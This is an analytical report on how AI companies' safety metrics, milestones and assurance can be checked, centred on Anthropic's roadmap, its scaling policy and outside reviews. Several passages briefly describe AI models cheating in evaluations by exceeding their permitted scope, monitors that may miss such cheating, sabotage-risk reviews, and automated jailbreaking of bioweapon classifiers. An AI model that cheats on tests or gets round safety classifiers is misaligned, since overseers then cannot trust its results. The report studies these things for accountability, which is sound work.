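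They found that many safety benchmarks, but not all, correlate highly with capability, and it was hard to predict by argument alone which ones would. They recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark also publish this correlation.

This is a good rule, but a high correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is useless. A more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes, and the companies with the most computing power may also have the largest safety teams. The estimates are also rough. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 62% is compatible with a true one of about 30% to 80%, a range that includes values the researchers treat as low (under 40%). MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are also easy to criticize, since both reward the replies that people prefer, and people prefer competent replies.

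The models in the study are now long out of date, and more recent results bear on the question only indirectly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, includes scores on HELM Safety, a suite of five safety tests. Most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98, and those from 2023 generally score lower. Safetywashing and real progress on safety would both produce this pattern, because capability and safety methods both improved over those years.

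A company can separate safety from capability in its own product by testing the same model with and without the safeguard. Microsoft tested a Phi-4 model with and without an instruction not to guess personal attributes. Because the model was the same in both tests, capability can't explain the improvement with the instruction.

### Few shared tests, and gains that cost something elsewhere

Readers could check a company's safety score more easily if other companies published results on the same tests, but they mostly don't. Stanford HAI looked at which results developers had reported for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on nine capability benchmarks and nine responsible AI benchmarks. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results but only 5 of the 63 for responsible AI, three of them for Claude Opus 4.5. Stanford HAI adds that companies do run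 safety tests internally, so the gaps reflect a lack of comparable disclosure, not a lack of testing.

Where shared results exist, the scores are often too close together to be useful. On HELM Safety, for example, a rise from 0.96 to 0.97 may not reflect a meaningful difference. Harder tests can show whether a system that performs well in ordinary use also performs well under attack. In an early version of a jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, nearly every system scored lower once testers tried to get round its safeguards.

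Improving one kind of safety can also damage another. Stanford HAI describes a study in which several institutions trained a shared model to recognise Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Stronger privacy protection cut the model's accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, and missed diagnoses rose by 21.4% at hospitals with less data. In a comparison of 11 language models, GPT-4 ranked first for robustness, while Llama 2 7B ranked first for avoiding toxic output, with a score of 0.98 out of 1. Mistral 7B did well on robustness but scored only 0.39 for avoiding toxic output.

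Stanford HAI concludes that gains on one dimension tend to come at the expense of another, though its own evidence is a little more mixed. In a study of image models, training on more varied pictures improved robustness, accuracy and explainability, with only minor losses in privacy and fairness. These studies cover specific tasks and don't show what will happen in a particular chatbot, but they are a good reason to publish a safety score beside the score most likely to fall when safety improves.

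### How much a clean test can show

Even a valid test has a limited number of questions, so a perfect score doesn't rule out rare failures. Suppose the content setting holds in all 300 test conversations. If it really failed 1% of the time and the conversations were independent, the chance of all 300 passing would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect result is therefore still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. For any fairly large test with no failures, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

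| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible | Failures this would mean in 100,000 similar conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 10,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 10 |

The calculation assumes the trials are independent. If the team wrote 30 scenarios and reworded each ten times, the 300 results may contain little more information than 30 would. The calculation also assumes the test conversations resemble real ones, which a red team's hard cases usually don't.

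By the same arithmetic, if a safeguard fails 1% of the time, an attacker who can retry freely has about a 95% chance of getting past it at least once in 300 attempts. A company should therefore report how often the safeguard holds against many attempts by a determined attacker.

Small samples also make it hard to see a trend. If the setting failed in 12 of 300 conversations last year and 9 of 300 this year, the company could truthfully report a 25% fall in failures. But the failure rate only fell from 4% to 3%, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about four percentage points to a rise of about two.

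A larger sample doesn't make an invalid test valid. OpenAI's 91% came from more than 1,000 conversations, so the random error is only about two points either way. A biased grader could easily cause a larger error, and testing 10,000 conversations wouldn't reduce it.

### Figures that worsen for good reasons

A count of flaws can rise because testers are looking harder, as CISA warned. For example, a company's product might have 100 serious flaws one year, of which testers find 30. The next year it has 80, and testers with better tools find 48. The published count has risen by 60%, although the product has become safer.

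The company can check this explanation by planting faults for testers to find. If they find six of 20 in the first year and 12 of 20 in the second, they have probably become about twice as good at finding them. Dividing each year's count by the share of planted faults found gives estimates of 100 and 80 faults. These are rough, because 20 is a small sample and planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

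Industry-wide counts of harm have the same weakness. The AI Incident Database, which relies on human editors and published sources, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, but more people were using AI, and journalists may have been paying more attention to it. Stanford HAI notes that coverage leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations that reported an AI incident was 8% in both years, though those affected tended to report more incidents each.

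Self-ratings can also fall for good reasons. In the same survey, the share of organisations that rated their incident response as excellent dropped from 28% to 18%. The organisations may have handled incidents worse, or learned enough to judge themselves more strictly.

### What happens when the metric becomes a target

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them to control the economy. People now apply this idea, known as Goodhart's law, to any measure that becomes a target. Targets can still do some good, but the measure becomes a less reliable guide to what it was meant to measure.

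The 96% may be a fair guide to how well the content setting works while nobody's pay depends on it. If the head of consumer products needs 98% to earn a bonus, engineers will study the test conversations that failed. Some of their fixes will protect real teenagers, and others will only teach the model to handle the wording of the test. Both kinds of fix will raise the score without anyone cheating.

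Managers may also stop distinguishing the measure from the goal, which accounting researchers call surrogation. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) found in laboratory experiments that people were more likely to treat a measure as the strategy itself when their pay depended on one measure of it than when it depended on several. In a follow-up published the next year, people who had helped choose the strategy were less likely to make this mistake. Because the participants were only acting as managers, these experiments show that the tendency exists but not how strong it is in a company's safety team. They do suggest involving the people who will be judged by a metric in deciding what it is for.

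A third danger is that a practice survives only for show. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, then keep those structures separate from daily work. A safety board that meets every month and approves everything would be an example, yet its count of reviews would look excellent. The company can test for this by recording what each review changed. If a year of reviews changes nothing, teams may have fixed problems beforehand to avoid embarrassment, but the company should then be able to point to some of those fixes.

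### How coverage can rise without a single extra review

The chatbot company launches 100 features in a quarter and reviews 60 of them before release. It sets a target of reviewing 95%. In the next quarter it again launches 100 and reviews 60, but it now exempts launches labeled "minor" from review. Managers give that label to 37 of the 40 unreviewed launches.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
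|---|---|---|
| All launches | 100 | 100 |
| Launches classed as minor | 0 | 37 |
| Launches that count towards the metric | 100 | 63 |
| Launches reviewed | 60 | 60 |
| Published coverage | 60% | 95% |
| Launches released without review | 40 | 40 |

The company has met its target, and every number in the table is accurate. Meeting the target under the old definition would have taken 35 more reviews.

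The new category may still be sensible. A corrected spelling mistake doesn't need a safety review, and exempting it leaves reviewers more time for risky features. Microsoft changed its rules for sorting products into risk levels partly so that requirements would fit each launch. The important questions are whether a company wrote the exemption before it knew which launches lacked a review, and whether someone other than the launch team applies it.

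Recalculating the first quarter's coverage under the new rule would largely show whether the company has made progress. If 37 of that quarter's unreviewed launches were also minor, coverage was already 95% and has not improved. To check whether the exemptions were justified, a safety reviewer could pick ten of the 37 exempted launches at random. But even if all ten were harmless, up to eight of the 37 could still have needed a review, at 95% confidence. With so few launches, the reviewer should check them all.

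### Warning signs and remedies

Several patterns should make a reader or a manager look more closely:

- Coverage rises, but the number of reviews does not.
- An exempt category grows faster than the product range.
- Scores improve on the familiar test but not on a new one.
- The metric improves while complaints and confirmed failures stay the same.
- A suspicious number of results land just on the right side of the target.

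The last of these patterns appeared in England when ambulance services had to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes a spike in recorded response times just under the limit. Any of these patterns can have an innocent cause, so they are reasons to check the records, not proof of gaming.

**Paired metrics** reveal some kinds of gaming. Alongside its review coverage, the company could publish how many launches were exempt and how many serious faults later turned up in those launches. A pair works only if gaming the first metric makes the second worse, and people can still shift the problem to something nobody measures.

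**Frozen definitions** stop a company from improving a number by changing what it counts. The company keeps the rule, test and grader the same for a fixed period and stores a dated copy of each. Microsoft's ASSERT, a free tool that turns written rules for an AI system into tests, uses versioned tests and scoring methods so that outsiders can repeat an evaluation. But a frozen test fits the product less well as the product changes, and engineers learn what is in it. When the company has to replace a test, it can run the old and new versions side by side for one period so that readers can see how much of any change comes from the switch.

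A company can make it harder to train a model for the test by hiding some of the test conversations from its engineers. If the model scores much better on the conversations they have seen than on the hidden ones, that suggests it has learned the test. The hidden set becomes less useful as engineers find out which kinds of conversation the model failed, so the company has to keep writing new ones. Outsiders can't inspect the hidden set, so they have to trust that it is fair.

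**Random checks** are the best protection against reclassification and poor records, because the people who fill in the log don't know which entries someone will examine. But they often miss rare problems. If one launch in 100 has a false record, a random check of 20 launches has only a one-in-five chance of including it.

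## Tracking milestones over time

The chatbot company needs a public record that keeps the old wording of its milestones. Suppose it misses its June 2027 deadline for teenage accounts, then edits its web page in August to promise the strict content setting on 98% of those accounts by December. A parent who reads the page in September will think the company is on schedule. Only the old wording shows that the company missed a date and lowered its target from 100%.

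### What to record

The basic document is a dated list of goals. Each entry gives the goal's exact wording, the original and current target dates, the person responsible and a link to the evidence. It also gives the day staff finished the work and the day they recorded it, which can be weeks apart. Instead of editing a published entry, the company adds a new one and moves the old wording to an archive linked from the same page.

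The company also has to decide what its grades mean before it has any results to grade.

| Status | Rule |
|---|---|
| Met | The company did everything in the first published wording by the first published date |
| Met late | It did everything, but after that date. The entry gives the number of days |
| Partly met | The date has passed and some of the work is missing. The entry names the missing part |
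| Changed | The wording or the date is different, and the goal is still open |
| Dropped | The company gave up the goal before its date arrived |

If 97% of teenage accounts have the setting on 30 June 2027, the milestone is partly met, even if the company is satisfied with that result. A goal on which the company made no progress needs a blunter label, such as "not met". "Changed" is a temporary grade. When the goal closes, it gets one of the other grades, and the change stays visible in its history. "Dropped" applies only before the deadline. Otherwise, a company could miss a goal and then announce that the goal was no longer useful.

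A company should explain each change to a milestone in enough detail that someone could disagree with it. Readers can judge whether a trade was sensible from "We moved four engineers to repair the age check, so this will be three months late", but not from "We reprioritised". The company should also state whether the new version is easier, harder or only clearer than the old one, since it could describe all three as clarifications. It should update the log on a fixed schedule, such as within 14 days of every target date, even if the only news is a delay.

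### When a definition changes

Many milestones depend on metrics that companies sometimes have good reasons to redefine. Suppose that in 2028 the chatbot company installs software that estimates users' ages. The company starts to count accounts whose holders claim to be adults but are probably under 18, and far fewer of those accounts have the strict setting on.

| Accounts counted | 30 June 2027 | 30 June 2028 |
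|---|---|---|
| Stated age under 18 | 97.0% | 99.8% |
| Stated age under 18, plus accounts that the software flags | 84.8% | 91.8% |

Coverage rose under either definition. But a reader who saw only the 2027 figure under the old definition and the 2028 figure under the new one would think it had fallen from 97.0% to 91.8%. To calculate the 2027 figure under the new definition, 84.8%, the company has to run its new software on records from 2027, so it needs to have kept them.

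A few rules, published in advance, deal with most cases:

- Recalculate earlier figures as far back as the records allow, starting with the baseline.
- Print the old and new figures side by side, and leave the old ones in the archive.
- If the records are missing, mark a break and claim no trend across it. Microsoft's switch to new types of customer document would need such a mark.
- Set the size of effect that triggers a recalculation, for example one percentage point, so that the company doesn't recalculate only when it helps.
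- Grade each milestone under the definition that applied when the company set it.

A case from 2024 illustrates the last rule. In the version history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished a round of model evaluations three days after the policy's three-month interval ended. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The longer interval may well be better, but the 2024 round was still late because the three-month interval applied at the time.

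### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic keeps a similar public record called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It created the roadmap in February 2026 with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the roadmap's contents as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", against which the company will openly grade its progress. Anthropic promises to report whether it achieves these goals, to set new ones when it does, and to keep past roadmaps available.

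The goals can change, and Anthropic promises only to "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. It hopes that public dates will push departments to cooperate on work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. Employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, see the full version of the goals, while the public version leaves out some details.

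The roadmap began with eight goals. Anthropic (2026) made 12 entries in the roadmap page's update log between 2 April and 19 October, and had added no more by 24 November. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives the old wording, with the target date for each version. The table combines the log and the archive.

| Goal | First date | Latest date | Outcome by 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
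| Start one to three "moonshot" security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Same | Two projects under way by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Same | Finished on 29 March |
| Moonshot project: first phase of a mock high-security research environment | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" by 30 September |
| Moonshot project: prototype for proving which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Same | Finished by 30 September |
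| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Same | Published on 10 June |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution, the document on how Anthropic wants its models to behave | 1 October 2026 | Same | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |
| Build internal red teaming that outperforms the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Same | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Same | Open |
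| Monitor all critical AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | Same | Open |
| Strengthen security in many areas | 1 July 2027 | Same | Open, with two areas added in October |
| Propose how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 | Same | Open, added in October |
| Propose ways to control the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | Same | Open, added in October |

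#### A goal with a stated test

The red-teaming goal is the best written of the set. In February, Anthropic promised to develop a method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The goal covered the classifiers that block dangerous requests and replies about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also named the test, which was to report whether its own findings were more substantial than the bounty's.

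The October entry reports that an automated system attacked three generations of classifiers, using eight questions that bounty hunters had also worked on. Across the 24 combinations of classifier and question, it beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in one. It took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months.

Readers can check this result against the archived wording of Anthropic's goal, and there are two differences. The bounties in the comparison concerned only biological weapons, while the goal also covered chemical ones. The system was also compared with the best single submission in each contest, although many people together may find more separate weaknesses than the best of them does alone. Its 23 wins and no losses are still strong evidence that the system works, but they don't show how many of the weaknesses Anthropic has fixed, which wasn't part of the goal.

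#### A deadline that moved

The mock research environment was meant to show how Anthropic would work under extreme security, including isolated networks and physical controls. On 5 May, ten days before the first phase was due, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September. It said it wanted the resources for broader security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. It also admitted that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

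This is a good entry, because Anthropic made it before the deadline and named the work that would benefit. The closing entry in October is less precise. Anthropic believed it had "broadly achieved the substantive components", but it had not focused on the physical security controls. A strict grader could call that partly met, although the first phase required only an inventory of components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Anthropic did report an inventory, and tests of how much the restrictions would slow people down. With fixed categories, it would have had to choose between "met late" and "partly met" and name anything missing.

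In the 5 May copy of the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) mistakenly gave the new deadline as 15 September in the list of goals, but the log had the correct date, 30 September. When Anthropic corrected the list in July, readers could also see from the log that the deadline hadn't slipped a second time.

#### A goal that Anthropic retired

The goal on Claude's Constitution had several parts. Anthropic reports that it kept the public text up to date and made interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, an important part of its alignment assessments. It tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended. It also checked a sample of its training data against the Constitution, but stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

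That amounts to "partly met", but Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, 18 days after it was due, while it reflects on which alignment goals are most effective. The explanation is candid, and stopping a check that finds nothing may be right. But the check may also have been too weak to find anything, and Anthropic doesn't mention testing this by planting bad examples in the data.

The roadmap has four areas: security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Alignment is now the only one without a dated goal, though Anthropic says it will at least keep the public Constitution current. The timing is awkward because Anthropic says on the same page that it is plausible its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

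Anthropic had already reworded this goal in July. In the February version, Anthropic promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In the July version, the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new text. The change has a sensible purpose, since a draft that no model uses hardly needs publishing. But Anthropic called it a clarification, and the entry should have said that the new version is easier to meet. If Anthropic rewrote the text in January and deployed the model in June, the deadline would move from April to September.

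#### Dates and easy goals

Anthropic recorded the policy goal as complete on 8 July, a week after the deadline, but it had published the proposals on 10 June, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. A reader who relied on the log would wrongly conclude that the proposals were late. It is debatable whether they fully meet the goal. Anthropic had promised proposals for managing AI risks globally, but it states in the framework that it wrote mainly for the US federal government, though it thinks many of the principles apply elsewhere (Anthropic, 2026).

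Two of the goals are hard to fail. After the data-retention report, Anthropic had six weeks to publish a new goal or announce that it wouldn't, and it announced that it wouldn't. The January goal on the pace of AI development has a similar alternative. Promises to reach a decision and report it are worth making, but a company shouldn't give them the same weight as a working safeguard.

Anthropic stated how confident it was about several goals when it set them, a practice worth copying. It was "highly confident" about the April goals and moderately confident about red teaming. Over several years, readers could check whether the company meets its high-confidence goals more often than the others, but the seven goals closed so far are too few for that.

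### Calculating the on-time share

Six of the goals were due by 24 November. The red-teaming goal is not one of them because it was due in January, though it was completed early. Two other goals due in January are still open, so counting only the completed one would make progress look better than it is.

Three of the six milestones (50%) were on time by their first published dates: the data report, the policy proposals and the output-proving prototype. By the latest dates, four (67%) were on time, because the deadline for the mock research environment was moved by four and a half months.

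The figures also depend on how the person counting treats two other goals.

| Method | By first dates | By latest dates |
|---|---|---|
| All six goals that were due | 3 of 6 (50%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| The retired goal left out | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| All six, with the April project launch counted as on time | 4 of 6 (67%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |

The launch was due on 1 April, but Anthropic wrote only that it had finished "by April 2nd", so it may have been on time. The strict method treats it as a day late because no earlier date is on record. Every figure in the last column also includes one goal that Anthropic counts as met because it was "broadly achieved". Without that goal, each figure would be one lower.

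So an honest person could report anything from 50% to 83%, and with so few goals, each decision moves the result by about 17 percentage points. A company with a list this short should publish the whole list and treat the percentage as secondary. If it also publishes a percentage, it should use the original target dates, because a company can reach 100% on the latest dates by postponing each goal before it is due. The latest dates are more useful to managers, who need to know whether they can rely on the current plan.

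The denominator can change within a goal too. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, and in October it added datacentre security and platform security to the list. The addition makes the goal more ambitious, but Anthropic should report the share completed separately for the original list and the longer one.

### Public goals or binding commitments

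Anthropic dropped a stronger promise in version 3 of the policy, the same revision that created the roadmap. Under earlier versions, once a model reached a given level of dangerous capability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, known as an AI Safety Level (ASL), or pause development and deployment.

In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but the results were often ambiguous. Governments had moved slowly. Some protections needed for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

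Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The argument has some merit, but any company could use it to avoid any burdensome promise, and outsiders can't test it until a developer pauses.

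In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say that they first reacted badly to the loss of the pause commitment, and they still think removing it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they had doubted that the company would ever pause, and the old policy let it lower its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. They conclude that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

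They also think the roadmap makes it easier to judge whether Anthropic's plans are realistic, and the first eight months support this view. Anyone can see from the log that a deadline moved in May and that Anthropic fell short of its alignment goal. Few companies volunteer such information. The roadmap's flexibility also allowed Anthropic to move staff in May to work it considered more urgent, when a rigid promise might have kept them on a project the company had come to doubt.

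Their main criticism of the design is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Outside review applies to its separate Risk Reports, and only in some circumstances. This matters because, in the October entries, Anthropic alone decided that "broadly achieved" was good enough and chose to drop the alignment goal. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or funding for the roadmap's goals. Such a promise would be easy to check and would not depend on what competitors do.

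The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and advises readers to plan accordingly. A companion post argues that going back on promises harms a company even when it has a strong reason, in part because people trust its next promise less. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts some of the blame on the company's behalf. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but concedes that people could easily get the impression that it had bound itself.

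#### The November statement

The dispute reached a wider public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, led by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, accuses Anthropic of using its safety image to attract investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. Signatories include the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and more than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, argued that a company can't credibly present itself as safe while weakening earlier commitments, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), which also notes that the letter is not a technical test of Anthropic's models.

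"Weakened" is fair, at least for future safeguards. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic kept its existing protections but loosened its promises about stronger ones. "Quietly" fits an earlier change better than the February one, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under the third level without having fully done so, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic could have noted in one line of its main version history that it had dropped the promise, but it didn't, although it discussed the change in a marked-up PDF linked from the same page. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

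#### What a roadmap can't replace

A goal such as "build a better red-teaming system by January" commits a company to do some work, while a pause commitment bars it from launching a model until the safeguards are ready. Anthropic could meet every goal on its roadmap on time and still release a model whose risks it considers too high. Meeting more of its goals on time therefore wouldn't answer its critics, who are asking what would make the company stop.

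A company can also pause development without having committed to do so. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of the policy that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei considers six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

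The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without a rule forcing it to. But Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, so it shows little about what the company would do if a finished model failed a safety test and a competitor was about to launch. The roadmap contained no goal or condition that would have let outsiders predict this delay or object if there were never another.

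A smaller company, like the chatbot company, can use both kinds of promise by putting most of its plans in a roadmap, where dates may move for good reasons, and keeping two or three fixed release conditions. One might be that no update goes live if the strict content setting fails more than 2% of the agreed test conversations. The company should write any emergency exception beside the condition, since many readers seem to have missed Anthropic's old escape clause, which was in a footnote. It should also name the person who can invoke the exception and log every use.

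### Do other developers publish anything similar?

By early December 2026, no other large AI developer appeared to publish a dated list of safety goals with a change log and an archive of old wording. In March 2026, Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's original policy. They hoped these companies would also adopt roadmaps, but worried that some would copy only the weaker commitments.

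The annual reports from Microsoft and Google mainly describe finished work. Among the schemes that several companies share, Thorn's undated lists of unfinished child-safety work come closest to tracking milestones over time.

Other developers have also changed their promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed the November statement, so he is not a neutral judge of Anthropic, but anyone can check this finding against the companies' old policies. A public log would have required each company to record when and why it ended its ban.

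## Deciding what counts as evidence and who checks it

Anthropic's roadmap shows when a goal changed, but Anthropic still decides whether it has met each goal. The credibility of a company's indicators depends on the evidence behind them and on who else has examined that evidence. Assurance means that someone outside the team that made a claim checks it, such as a colleague in another department, a paid auditor or a government tester.

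### Six kinds of evidence

The table runs from the weakest kind of evidence to the strongest, using the chatbot company's promise about teenage accounts.

| Evidence | Example | What it can establish | What it can't establish | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | "We protect teenagers" | The company has taken a public position | Anyone has acted on it | Almost nothing |
| Published policy | The full rule on the strict content setting, with its exceptions | What the company promised, so that others can recognise a breach | Staff follow the rule | Some drafting, and embarrassment if the company breaks the rule |
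| Figure from internal records | The setting was on for 97% of teenage accounts | How far the safeguard reached, if the records are right | The records are right, or the setting works | Little, if the company already keeps the records |
| Test result with its method | The setting held in 96% of 300 difficult conversations, with the definition and grading rules | How the safeguard performed in that test | How it performs in real use, or whether the company left out worse results | Weeks of skilled work |
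| Result that outsiders repeated | A university team got a similar result with its own conversations | The result doesn't depend on the company's staff or choice of questions | Anything outsiders can't reach, such as unreleased models | More skilled work, plus access to the product |
| Audit with internal access | An auditor read the launch log, interviewed staff and reran some tests | Whether the records match what people do, and what the company left out | The product is safe, or the practice will last | The highest, in money, staff time and confidentiality |

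The order is only a rough guide, because strong evidence can be irrelevant to the question being asked. An audit of the launch log won't show whether the content setting works in Portuguese, but a modest test in that language might.

Most figures that AI companies publish come from internal records, including nearly everything in Thorn's child-safety report, which nobody audited. A company could make such a figure more reliable at little expense by having someone in finance who doesn't report to the head of consumer products recount the teenage accounts from the raw data. This check is weaker than an outsider's because that person works for the company, but it would catch arithmetic mistakes and convenient exclusions.

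Outsiders who see only a test result may not notice that the test was too easy to pass. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests for dangerous capabilities had lacked basic techniques for getting a model to do its best, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. A model that scores low on such a test may be harmless, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to draw out its abilities. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had greatly underestimated what its models could do. It had recorded the limitations in an internal report, which an auditor with access could have read.

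### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO helps write the standard for AI management systems but doesn't certify anyone. A company hires a certification body, whose auditors usually start with the documents: the AI policy, the risk assessment, the objectives, and the list of controls the company applies, with its reasons for leaving others out. They then interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

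At the chatbot company, an auditor might ask who is responsible for the objective on teenage accounts, and what managers did when coverage was 97% instead of 100%. The auditor wouldn't normally try to make the chatbot produce sexual content. If the setting failed in a fifth of conversations, the company could still pass, as long as it had measured the failures, compared them with its own risk limits and followed its process for dealing with them.

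It makes sense to examine a company's risk management system rather than its product, because a test result may be out of date after the next model update, while a habit of testing every update can last for years. But a certificate is evidence only that the company has an organised way of managing risk.

Companies tend to make certification sound more significant than it is. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025 as independent validation of its framework for managing AI risk. Google's 2025 report lists certifications on its page of "outcomes", although a certificate doesn't measure harm. Readers should check the scope printed on the certificate, which may cover only one product or division, and whether a national accreditation body has approved the certifier. The company chooses and pays the certifier, and usually keeps the audit report private. The company could tell readers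 much more by publishing how many failures to meet the standard the auditors found and how long it took to correct them.

### Who checks frontier developers

#### Government institutes

Government testers have less commercial reason than most to please a company. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models cheated in its tests by exceeding the permitted scope or doing something the rules prohibited. AISI used an automated monitor to review the full record of each model's reasoning and actions, and checked the monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified. It treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

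NIST similarly warns that it may not have found every case of cheating in records of earlier tests. People confirmed each case it reported, but its search tool may have missed others. Companies that use AI to grade their own tests should publish the same kind of warning. These government results concern how models behave, so they can't be used to judge whether a company reviews its launches or meets its deadlines.

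#### Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a full outside review only when the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and its officers, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the omissions are that serious. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to ask for a review at any time, and it must approve the choice of reviewer.

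The terms of a full review are good. The reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days on the quality of the reasoning and whether the public redactions are reasonable. The reviewer can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't have close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff.

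METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though some places needed more analysis. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is more critical. It concludes that Anthropic didn't adequately support its claim, in the February 2026 Risk Report, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research.

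METR found the argument for a low risk too weak, but it did not find that the risk was high. The review is still more useful to readers than most praise would be, because Anthropic gave METR private material and METR published an unfavourable conclusion. METR (2026) released its original review with an updated one that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It also listed the differences, so readers can see what changed after METR and Anthropic talked.

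The next report had less outside review at first. When Anthropic published it in August, the Trust had not asked for a review, Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has since been reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. But SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, and a reviewer under the full procedure would not. Readers need to check which kind of review a report has had, because "external review" can refer to either.

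Anthropic also promises to commission a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That review has the same limit as an ISO certificate, since Anthropic specifies that it will cover compliance with procedure and not results.

#### Evaluators inside the company

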